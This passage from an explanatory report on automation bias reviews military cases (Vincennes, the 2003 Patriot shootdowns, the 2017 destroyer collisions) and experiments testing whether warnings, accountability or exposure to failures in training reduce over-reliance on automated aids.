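The senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's findings disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label, the crew would still have classed it as "unidentified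 assumed hostile" and would probably have acted the same way. If he was right, cross-checking the altitude perfectly might not have saved the airliner.

Crowe also thought officers could not double-check every piece of data in a battle. He wanted them to confirm the reports that could change the decision, such as a report of descending altitude just before the captain has to fire. This is practical because a glance at a console takes a second or two, and an officer has time to do that for a few reports.

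### Tactical decision making under stress

Crist recommended that the Navy consider a programme to study how stress affects the people who run complex warships. Crowe asked for changes to the Aegis displays so that a captain could separate crucial information from the rest and see on the large screen whether a contact was climbing or descending. In 1990 the Navy began the research programme Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which worked on both problems. It ran for most of the decade, and two of its psychologists, Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, edited the main published account in 1998.

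The researchers built a prototype display that plotted a contact's height and range over time, so that an officer could see a climb as a rising line instead of comparing successive numbers. It also showed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the contact was, so an officer who had decided it was an F-14 would see the conflicting evidence alongside the supporting evidence. Such a display should encourage people to weigh the information themselves, which people affected by automation bias fail to do.

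The researchers focused team training on how crews share information. They taught crew members to offer information before anyone asked for it, and leaders to give short, regular summaries of the situation so that others could notice if they understood it differently. They also developed stress exposure training, in which trainees learn how stress affects them, practise a skill in calm conditions, and then practise it again as instructors add noise, time pressure and workload.

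The new method of debriefing was called team dimensional training. After an exercise, the instructor asked the team to review its own performance under four headings: information exchange, communication, supporting behaviour (noticing and correcting a colleague's mistake) and leadership. In earlier debriefings, the instructor had often gone through the events in order and listed errors. On Vincennes, a team used to the new method might have asked why nobody had compared the spoken altitude with the displayed one, and made a habit of comparing them.

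Most of this training was about checking what colleagues say, since those checks had failed. Some of it should carry over to automation, because a sailor who has learned to look for a second source can do so for a computer's output as well as a shipmate's report. TADMUS also produced a critical-thinking course for naval officers, which its designers tested in simulators.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

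Deference to automation played a much clearer role when US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Patriot is a mobile system for defending against aircraft and missiles. Its radar finds them, its computer classifies them, and a small crew in a van controls the launchers. In semi-automatic mode the crew must approve each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it.

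A Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq early on 23 March, local time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The battery's crew sent an IFF query and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's IFF had lost power without the aircrew knowing. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

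The Patriot crew accepted the computer's classification but had little to check it against. The lack of an IFF reply was not independent confirmation, because it was already one of the criteria the computer used to classify a target as a missile. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of IFF that every coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

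The Patriot crew's best check was to wait. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust Patriot, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

The benefit of better training would have depended on how much time the crew had. The British inquiry estimated about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, estimated less than ten seconds. A trained crew could have used a minute to call the neighbouring battery, for example, but would hardly have had time to read the display in ten seconds.

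The second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was shot down partly because of a precaution that commanders had taken after losing the Tornado. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who led its study of the two shootdowns, describes the events in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode the system fired once a launcher was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit the F/A-18 instead.

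This officer meant to make the decision himself rather than leave it to the machine, but he either didn't know or had forgotten what the system would do in its current mode. Like the Asiana captain who thought the autothrottle was still holding his speed, he needed to understand the automation's modes better. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18.

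### The diagnosis

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified several faults besides the crews' trust in the software. The encrypted IFF performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared much less information than planners assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Army had also set up Patriot to run largely automatically and trained its operators to trust the software. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack but poorly suited Iraq, where batteries faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights.

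Those figures show how an accurate system can still shoot down friendly aircraft. Patriot destroyed two coalition aircraft, about one for every 20,500 flights. But because there were so few enemy missiles to shoot at, those two aircraft made up 2 of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%. Crews who judged Patriot by the number of aircraft it had left alone would think it nearly infallible, but when they were about to fire, they needed to know how many of its engagements had been against friendly aircraft.

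At that rate, a crew that refused half of the wrong engagements could also have refused up to 11% of the right ones without making more errors overall, by the condition given earlier for training to reduce total errors. This estimate is rough because it rests on 11 cases and leaves out any false tracks that crews had already rejected. It also counts all errors equally, although an Iraqi Scud that Patriot failed to engage in 1991 killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia, far more than died in the two aircraft.

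The Army's board of inquiry blamed training directly. Its reports are classified, but Hawley quotes its criticism that the Army taught "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, by repeating a fixed routine until they could do it quickly. Commanders took a well-executed drill as proof that a crew was ready. But a drill in which the computer identifies every track correctly teaches people to agree with the computer. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, yet the Army had not taught operators this.

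Hawley's best-known argument is that a highly automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew may have the authority to refuse a launch, but if they don't know how the system classifies tracks or when it tends to fail, they have no basis for doubting it. They then approve whatever it recommends, and requiring their consent only delays the launch.

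This is a strong case for training, but Hawley did not conclude that training would be enough. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise such a system. They have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, then grasp an unfamiliar situation within seconds. The general who commissioned his study had described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley said it was in many respects unreasonable to expect reliable supervision under those conditions. He therefore also wanted to change the system's design and the personnel practices that moved operators on before they became expert.

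### What the Army changed

Immediately after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Later changes gave operators more control. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It serves the purpose of the improvised standby arrangement without the risk that a "ready" order will result in firing.

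The Army also tried a fire coordination centre at battalion level, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, to give decision-makers a wider picture than two operators in a van could have. Vincennes had such a centre, and a false report still passed through it unchecked, so adding people provides more protection only if some of them look at the data themselves.

Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and began teaching crews how to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications. According to Hawley, the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. This part of the retraining addresses deference most directly, because it gives operators a reason to check the system and a way to do it. The Defense Science Board had gone further and asked for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", so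 that crews would not know in advance which tracks were false.

Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school then tried a more thorough reform. They wrote new lessons, brought in expert operators as instructors, and trained soldiers from a working Patriot unit through deliberate practice, repeated work on difficult cases with feedback on each attempt. Hawley reported that the training worked well and that the soldiers responded well to it. The Army let units acquire the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered the most important part. In 2017 he wrote that courses were still not substantially longer and that most of the changes were additions to an old curriculum.

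Later tests support his complaint. The Army tested a software upgrade after training a unit on it in 2005 and 2006, and Hawley reported that friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. His team had warned beforehand that the unit was completing its training events without reaching the required standard. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found in fiscal year 2017 that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, as it had found in three earlier tests of Patriot upgrades. Before the 2017 test, DOT&E had reported that there was no money to fix the problem and that management had accepted the risk to the test.

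These findings do not show that deference to automation was the cause, since a crew can fail in a complex engagement for many other reasons. But testers kept finding the crews unprepared for 14 years after the shootdowns, so the retraining evidently did not solve the problem.

The lasting change was in how the Army uses Patriot. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) reports that the Army no longer uses automatic mode because of the friendly-fire incidents, although the system still has it. The Army's guidance when it first fielded Patriot in the 1980s had also ruled out automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, the computer still classifies the track and recommends what to do, but a person approves the launch. Requiring approval prevents a repeat of the F/A-18 accident, in which nobody meant to fire, but gives less protection against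 accidents like the Tornado one, in which the crew chose to fire.

### Army and Navy doctrine compared

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses Patriot and Aegis to argue that organisations can create automation bias or restrain it. Both systems can track threats, recommend a response and, if allowed, fire without human input. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, whereas the Navy preferred human decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned them that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty.

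The Army and Navy doctrines did differ, and the Army evidence fits that contrast well. Official guidance, drills and the memory of apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 all pushed Patriot crews towards accepting the computer's output. The Vincennes case fits less well. Kahn and colleagues argue that its crew, trained to be sceptical of the system, failed to trust it when it was right, and they write that Aegis had identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft. The official investigation contradicts the claim about identification. Admiral Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew had to decide what kind of aircraft it was.

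The investigation also did not find that the crew distrusted Aegis. The air-defence officer didn't look at the display, so he could not have compared it with his colleague's report and decided that it was wrong. The 1991 manual is also weak evidence about Vincennes, since it appeared three years after the shootdown. It includes a warning about IFF, but under its guidance sailors should still assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. A crew following that advice could also have shot down the Tornado.

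Design differences also make it harder to credit doctrine with the results. Aegis crews can turn on some automatic functions, such as querying IFF within a chosen area or assigning identities to tracks, and leave others off. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence it. Its designers had adapted the logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no airliners or returning bombers could be mistaken for targets. The Army's preference for automatic mode was therefore riskier than it would have been with a more adjustable system.

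Three shootdowns in two wars cannot show which doctrine is safer without a count of how often each service's crews caught errors. Automating the decision to fire might not have saved Flight 655, since an automatic rule would have relied on the same unanswered warnings and closing course.

### USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, 2017

In the summer of 2017, two US Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships within ten weeks of each other, killing 17 sailors. Unlike the groundings of the Royal Majesty and the USS Guardian, these collisions had little to do with over-reliance on automation.

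USS Fitzgerald collided with the container ship ACX Crystal off Japan on 17 June, killing seven of the destroyer's crew. The main failure was poor seamanship. The Navy's report that autumn found that Fitzgerald had to give way and that its officer of the deck, who was in charge of the bridge watch, did not manoeuvre in time, sound the danger signal or call the captain. Sailors had not tuned the radar properly. Supervisors did not use the Automatic Identification System, through which merchant ships broadcast their positions, which was disuse of automation rather than deference to it.

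USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore on 21 August, killing ten, after the destroyer's controls confused its crew. The helmsman was struggling to steer and manage the engines at once, so the captain ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles at the next console. While transferring the throttles on the touch screens, someone also moved the steering there by mistake. The helmsman's wheel no longer worked, and he reported that the ship had lost steering, although it was working at the other console. When the crew tried to slow down, only one of the two propeller shafts responded at first, because the throttles on the screen were no longer linked, and this turned the ship further into the tanker's path.

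The NTSB, which investigated the McCain collision, blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the touch-screen design made mistakes more likely, and that the throttles gave the sailor no physical sign that they were out of step. The crew had been steering in a backup manual mode, which used less automation than was available and removed a safeguard by letting one console take control without the other's agreement. Training them to be more suspicious of automated aids would not have shown them which console had the steering.

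The Navy dealt with this partly by changing the equipment. In August 2019 it announced plans to put physical throttles back on destroyers that had the touch-screen system, after sailors surveyed across the fleet had asked for them. Anyone standing next to a lever can see and feel its position, so the crew no longer has to learn to notice a mismatch that was easy to miss on the screen.

### The new ship-driving courses

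The training problem predated the collisions. According to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, in 2003 the Navy abolished its six-month classroom and simulator course for new surface warfare officers, who run its ships. It replaced the course with computer-based lessons that officers worked through aboard their first ship, a change the Navy said saved about $50 million a year. From late 2010, it again gave new officers classroom and simulator training before their first sea posting.

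The software course cannot fully explain the 2017 collisions, because most of the junior officers standing watch on the two destroyers would have joined after the Navy dropped it. It could have affected them indirectly, since officers who started between 2003 and 2010 were by then senior enough to supervise and teach them.

After the collisions, the Navy lengthened its two existing courses for junior officers and planned new ones devoted to ship driving. Before 2017 an officer had to complete 174 hours of ship-driving training in the first few years of service. As of November 2019, the Navy planned to raise that to 535 hours.

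| Course | When officers take it | Hours before the collisions | Hours from June 2019 | Hours planned from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Division Officer Course | On joining | 113 | 126 | 126 |
| Junior Officer of the Deck, later Officer of the Deck Phase I | Before the first sea posting | None | 158 | 241 |
| Officer of the Deck Phase II | After the first sea posting | None | None | 102 |
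| Advanced Division Officer Course | After the first sea posting | 61 | 77 | 66 |
| Total | | 174 | 361 | 535 |

The Navy added material to the basic course on the international rules for avoiding collisions, radar navigation and the tools that help officers drive a ship. It added harder manoeuvres to the advanced course and raised simulator time from 24 hours to 36. The Junior Officer of the Deck course, first run in June 2019, had trainees practise a range of manoeuvres in varying seas and weather. Its planned replacement would add more advanced radar techniques.

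The Navy modelled the programme on its training for littoral combat ships, small warships whose crews rotate and so have less time to learn at sea. Officers on these ships practise repeatedly in detailed simulators ashore. To give other officers the same practice, the Navy planned simulator centres in San Diego, due in June 2021, and Norfolk, Virginia, due in January 2023. It expected to spend about $467 million on the centres and courses through fiscal year 2025.

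The Navy also introduced ten skill checks spread over an officer's career, from initial training to command of a ship. Officers seeking to qualify for command had been able to retake the ship-handling test as often as they liked, but in 2018 the Navy limited them to three attempts. Five of the 256 officers tested that year failed to qualify and could not advance further. From September 2018 officers also had to keep a handwritten logbook recording the length and complexity of every watch, special manoeuvre and simulator session. Pilots have long kept similar records. If someone reviews it, a logbook can reveal that an officer has qualified with very little time on the bridge.

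Most of this training teaches ship-handling skills, which the Fitzgerald's officers had lacked. It may also reduce deference to automation indirectly, because an officer who can fix the ship's position by radar can check GPS, and one who knows the collision rules can tell when a computer's suggested course breaks them. But officers who can make these checks may not do so when every display looks normal. The course descriptions don't indicate that instructors plant a false GPS position or a misplaced reef to see whether trainees notice. GAO found that the Navy had not done enough to establish whether the courses work even for ship driving.

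Norway had a comparable accident on 8 November 2018, when the frigate Helge Ingstad collided with the tanker Sola TS and later sank. The frigate's bridge team mistook the tanker's lights for a stationary object near an oil terminal. Norwegian investigators found that a shortage of navigators had led the navy to clear officers for watch duty sooner and with less experience than before, and to have inexperienced officers train others. They recommended changes to bridge training and to the standards for qualifying watch officers. As on the Fitzgerald, the main need was for more experienced people on the bridge.

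## Experiments that warned people about automation bias

American Airlines warned its pilots before the Cali crash about relying too much on the flight management system, and the Army taught Patriot crews after the 2003 shootdowns that their system could be wrong. To test whether such warnings make people check more, psychologists have given people different instructions and then had them all use the same faulty aid.

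### Three instructions for 144 students

Skitka's report to NASA describes an experiment in which 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, each flew four simulated flights. They did the same desktop task as the 80 students in the earlier experiment, tracking a moving target while watching a map and four gauges for events that required a button press. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives, such as announcing that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not.

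In each pair, the student acting as pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

As before, the experimenters told everyone that the aid could err but the gauges and map could not. Some students heard only that they *could* verify the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and others heard that they *must*. A third group also had to verify every directive, and learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each directive.

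| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Can verify | 3.84 | 64% |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 55% |
| Must verify, with automation bias explained | 2.59 | 43% |

Students who heard the explanation made about a third fewer commission errors than students given the ordinary "can verify" instruction. They still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives, although checking the right gauge or the map would have shown that each one was wrong.

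The explanation's own contribution is less clear, because the students who received it had also been ordered to verify. They should therefore be compared with the students who received only the order. Skitka reports a statistically reliable difference between these two groups too, but the averages and spreads in the report support it only weakly. With about 32 crews per instruction, the gap of 0.72 errors is only about 1.6 times its standard error (a measure of how much such a gap varies by chance). The gap of 1.25 errors between the explanation and the ordinary instruction is about 2.7 times its standard error. The order and the explanation together clearly worked better than ordinary instruction, but the explanation may not have added much to the order.

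Neither the order alone nor the on-screen prompt had a measurable effect. One likely reason is that checking takes effort and usually confirms the aid's advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A prompt that appears with every directive, right or wrong, doesn't help operators tell when checking is likely to reveal a mistake.

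Having a second person made no measurable difference either, and a parallel study with professional crews also found that automation bias persisted in pairs. Skitka had considered that a partner might make things worse, since people often try less hard in groups. In one earlier experiment, people watching a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people watching alone. The co-pilots in Skitka's experiment also had sums to do, and a colleague who only monitored might have caught more.

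### Wrong advice and missing alerts

The crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce, and 51% of participants missed at least one. The instructions, the prompt and the second person made no measurable difference to these omission errors. In the journal version of the study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise reported that training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

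A wrong directive appears at a particular moment and names the gauge or map point concerned, so a student who remembers the warning knows where to look. When an alert is missing, nothing prompts the student to check. To catch the problem, the student has to keep scanning four gauges and a map while following a moving target, and has to notice that a needle is out of range within the ten seconds before it returns to normal. A few minutes of instruction may not be enough to build that scanning routine.

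Another of Skitka's studies supports this explanation. Seventy students imagined piloting a twin-engined aircraft after a loud bang. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to an airport. Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, and the average was 0.01. When they saw both sources, the students mostly followed whichever was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look at the other evidence, not because they look at it and dismiss it. If so, a warning that gets someone to look once, at the right moment, could prevent the error.

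But the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect on omission errors. If the explanation had cut them by a third, as it did commission errors, the groups would have differed by about 0.6 errors, or 1.3 standard errors. An experiment of this size would usually miss a difference that small.

### Whether warnings make people reject good advice

Skitka's report does not give the rate at which the 144 students wrongly rejected correct directives, so we can't tell whether the explanation improved their decisions overall. Compared with ordinary instruction, the explanation led students to reject an additional 21% or so of the wrong directives. By the condition given earlier, if an aid is right 94% of the time, that gain disappears once people also reject more than about 1.3% of the right directives. The risk of rejecting correct directives was probably small in this task, because students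 who checked one would have found that the gauge or map confirmed it. The main drawback would have been the time spent checking.

The participants were also students with a few minutes of training, and the experimenters tested them immediately afterwards. The results don't show whether the explanation would still affect anyone a month later, or whether it would work on a professional with years of good experience with an aid.

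In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) measured responses to both right and wrong advice in three experiments, the first with 175 university students and the others with 198 and 243 people recruited online. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Participants imagined they were clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease by judging whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples for them. It mislabelled 10, all with the same 60–40 mix of colours. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

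In the first experiment, Vicente and Matute told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. They told the rest nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, everyone using the AI read that such systems can help reduce human error. The warned group also read that these systems are fallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The third experiment added a group who sorted every sample without the AI.

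| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on equally mixed samples where it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 6% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 6% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 3% |
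| 3 | General warning, but no AI | 4% | 13% |

These warnings did little to discourage people from following good advice. Students who learned that 20% of the advice was wrong made about 2.1 errors over the 60 samples, compared with 3.4 for students who heard nothing about accuracy. The task was easy, though, and anyone who doubted a correct label could confirm it from the picture. A warning could lead people to reject more good advice when they cannot easily check it.

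The benefit of the warnings was less consistent. In the first experiment, the students told about the 20% error rate differed reliably from the uninformed students only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The general warning worked in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third, although the wording was the same. In those two experiments combined, the error rate on samples where the AI was wrong was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it.

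Vicente and Matute also argue that the warning protected people from repeating the AI's mistake after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, the warned group then misclassified 15% of the critical samples, compared with 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for people who had never used the AI. Only the unwarned group differed reliably from the people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

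In the first experiment, the uninformed students followed the AI's wrong advice most often, even though they estimated its error rate more accurately than either informed group. They guessed that 22% of its advice was wrong, and the true figure was 17%. Ignorance of the error rate therefore does not explain why people followed the AI. The results also fit poorly with Skitka's view that people defer because they fail to look at other evidence. The tissue sample appeared directly below the AI's label, and people working alone classified these samples correctly 96% of the time. Some participants may have barely glanced at the sample, but others probably looked at it and accepted the label anyway.

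These experiments warned people about the machine's mistakes. All of Skitka's 144 students received that warning, and those given the explanation were also told that people tend to over-rely on such aids. Vicente and Matute did not test a warning about over-reliance, so their mixed results neither confirm nor refute the benefit Skitka found. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people still followed an AI's wrong recommendations after learning about its limitations and possible sources of error.

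The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to make the people who oversee those systems aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that providers may interpret this as only a duty to notify people. In the experiments in this section, a notice that the system could err had a small and unreliable effect.

### Making people answer for their decisions

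Other researchers have tried to reduce deference to automation by making people accountable. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) defines accountability as being prepared to explain one's actions to others, and responsibility as an obligation to do something. The approach makes sense because people who share a task with a machine can feel that the task is partly the machine's job. In Skitka's experiment with 80 students, those who thought they could offload responsibility onto the aid made more errors.

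Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. This does not show that imposing accountability works, because careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of imposing accountability more directly in a flight simulation published in 2000. Before the task began, they made some participants responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants checked the aid more and made better decisions, according to the summary in *Check the box!* (2023).

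Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, that one and a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss, and says they showed that accountability reduced both omission and commission errors. If the effect on omission errors is real, accountability reduced a kind of error that explaining the bias had not measurably reduced. Someone who expects to answer for every missed event has a reason to keep scanning even when the aid gives no alert.

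*Check the box!* reports a later experiment in which accountability did not work. Its 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The experimenters planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages. The software recorded their clicks, the pages they visited and the time they spent on each level of the dashboard.

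One group read only a basic description of the dashboard. A second also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was therefore essential to check all relevant information before deciding. A third read that data-protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the choice, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

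The warning about errors increased checking, but the message about responsibility did not, even though it made people feel more responsible. They rated their agreement that they had checked the dashboard out of responsibility at 3.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 in the group given only the basic description. Both messages included an instruction to verify the ratings, but only the warning gave the dashboard's errors as the reason. This fits Skitka's result that telling people to verify had no measurable effect on its own.

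The type of accountability may also help explain why the result of *Check the box!* differed from those of the flight simulations. People held accountable for accuracy have to find the right answer, but people who must explain a choice can often cite the dashboard's own ratings. *Check the box!* did not compare the two types, so this is only a possible explanation.

Across the whole sample, people who checked more tended to choose better applicants, and the people warned about errors thought they had chosen better. But Vicente and Matute cite the experiment among those that do not clearly show that such warnings protect decisions from wrong advice. *The application of AI in digital HRM*, by Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, reports another recruitment experiment, in which neither stressing responsibility nor explaining the AI's shortcomings changed the relationship between how widely people searched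 the applicants and how well they chose.

Wilkins points out that in earlier accountability studies the researcher was present as an authority figure, while most people who work with automation have nobody supervising them in person. Wilkins therefore ran a test without an authority figure, in which forty people played a simulation where they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and scored differently, but did not differ reliably in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The game contained no wrong advice, so it did not measure automation bias. Wilkins also notes that most accountability experiments had been short, and that nobody knew how long the effect lasts or how often an organisation would have to renew it.

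## Experiments that exposed trainees to automation failures

In failure exposure, an automated aid fails without notice during training and trainees have to deal with the result, whereas trainees who are only warned must take someone else's word that the aid can fail. Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the 2010 review that found training could not prevent automation bias, worked with colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology for several years to compare the two methods. They warned every participant, so their experiments measured what exposure adds to a warning.

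### A spacecraft cabin on a desktop computer

The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Its five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, temperature and other cabin conditions within set limits. They run automatically until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a sensor that gives false readings. The operator then has to identify the cause and send the right repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the order is wrong, the fault remains and the operator has to continue controlling the subsystem by hand.

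An automated aid raises an alarm when it detects a fault, names the cause and recommends what to do. The most automated version also carries out the repair once the operator approves. The operator has other duties, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute, so checking the aid leaves less time for those duties.

AutoCAMS hides the tank levels, flow rates and graphs that would confirm or contradict a diagnosis. The operator clicks on a reading to see it for ten seconds, and the software records each click. The experimenters worked out in advance which readings an operator needs to check each diagnosis. The verification score is the share of those readings that the operator opened between the alarm and the first repair order, so an operator who opens three of four scores 0.75. Clicks made while no alarm is showing measure how closely the operator watches for faults that the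 aid might miss.

Scores from different experiments are not always comparable. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey counted every reading relevant to a diagnosis, and participants averaged 0.60. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch counted only strictly necessary readings, and participants averaged more than 0.90. Participants in the 2012 study gradually stopped opening readings that were merely useful but kept opening the necessary ones. They had arguably learned which checks they could safely drop, though by the broader measure they were becoming complacent.

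### False diagnoses in training

The Berlin group's first exposure experiment had 24 participants. All of them heard a warning that the aid could fail, and some also received false diagnoses from it during training. Bahner and colleagues found that in the later test, the exposed participants checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard the warning. But they did not open more readings when the aid reported no fault, because they still assumed it would alert them if something was wrong.

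The evidence that exposure improved decisions was much weaker. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 5 of the 24 participants (21%) accepted it. With so few errors, a difference between two groups of equal size would have been statistically significant only if all five errors had occurred in the warned group. Participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis had generally checked less beforehand, so more checking would plausibly prevent some errors, but the experiment directly showed only that exposure increased checking.

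### Missed alarms in training

In the 2008 experiment, Bahner and colleagues made the aid fail in the opposite way. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The students learned to diagnose faults by hand in a four-hour session and learned to use the aid on another day. The experimenters told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

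During training, the aid detected and correctly diagnosed all ten faults for the warned group but failed to report two of the ten for the exposed group. To make sure the exposed group noticed the aid's failures, the experimenters had these students write down every fault and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid correctly diagnosed 11, failed to report the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

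While the aid was still working perfectly, the exposed group opened about 19 readings a minute in the two minutes before each fault, compared with about 14 for the warned group. This extra checking helped when the aid first failed to raise an alarm. In the warned group, 8 of 10 people (80%) made an omission error, meaning they did not respond before the cabin reached an extremely critical state, compared with 2 of 11 (18.2%) in the exposed group.

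The difference had almost disappeared by the second missed alarm, when 2 of 9 people in the warned group (22.2%) and 2 of 11 in the exposed group (18.2%) made errors. These counts leave out two of the 23 students at the first missed alarm and three at the second. Even if the student missing from the warned group's second count had erred again, that group's errors would have fallen from eight to three.

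The warned group therefore seems to have learned as much from one real failure as the exposed group did from two failures and an experimenter's feedback. The thirteenth fault may have been easier to spot than the tenth. The exposed group did equally well on both, which is evidence against this, though with only two errors it had little room to improve. The second missed alarm came only three faults after the first, so the experiment does not show how long the warned group would have remembered the lesson.

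If people learn this much from a single failure, the main benefit of exposure is that they can learn from it in training, where it does no harm. This matters most when failures are rare. An officer on the Royal Majesty who had already lost a GPS signal in a simulator might have checked the ship's GPS position against Loran-C, but the officers on watch learned that lesson only when the ship ran aground.

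The exposed group's training did not help it handle the wrong diagnosis at the end. Of the 23 participants in the two groups, 17 (74%) accepted the diagnosis, split almost equally between the groups. By then the aid had failed to report two faults in the test, and the exposed group had experienced two more such failures in training. Experience with an unreliable alarm did not lead them to check the aid's diagnosis when the alarm did sound.

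### Why the lesson stays with one function

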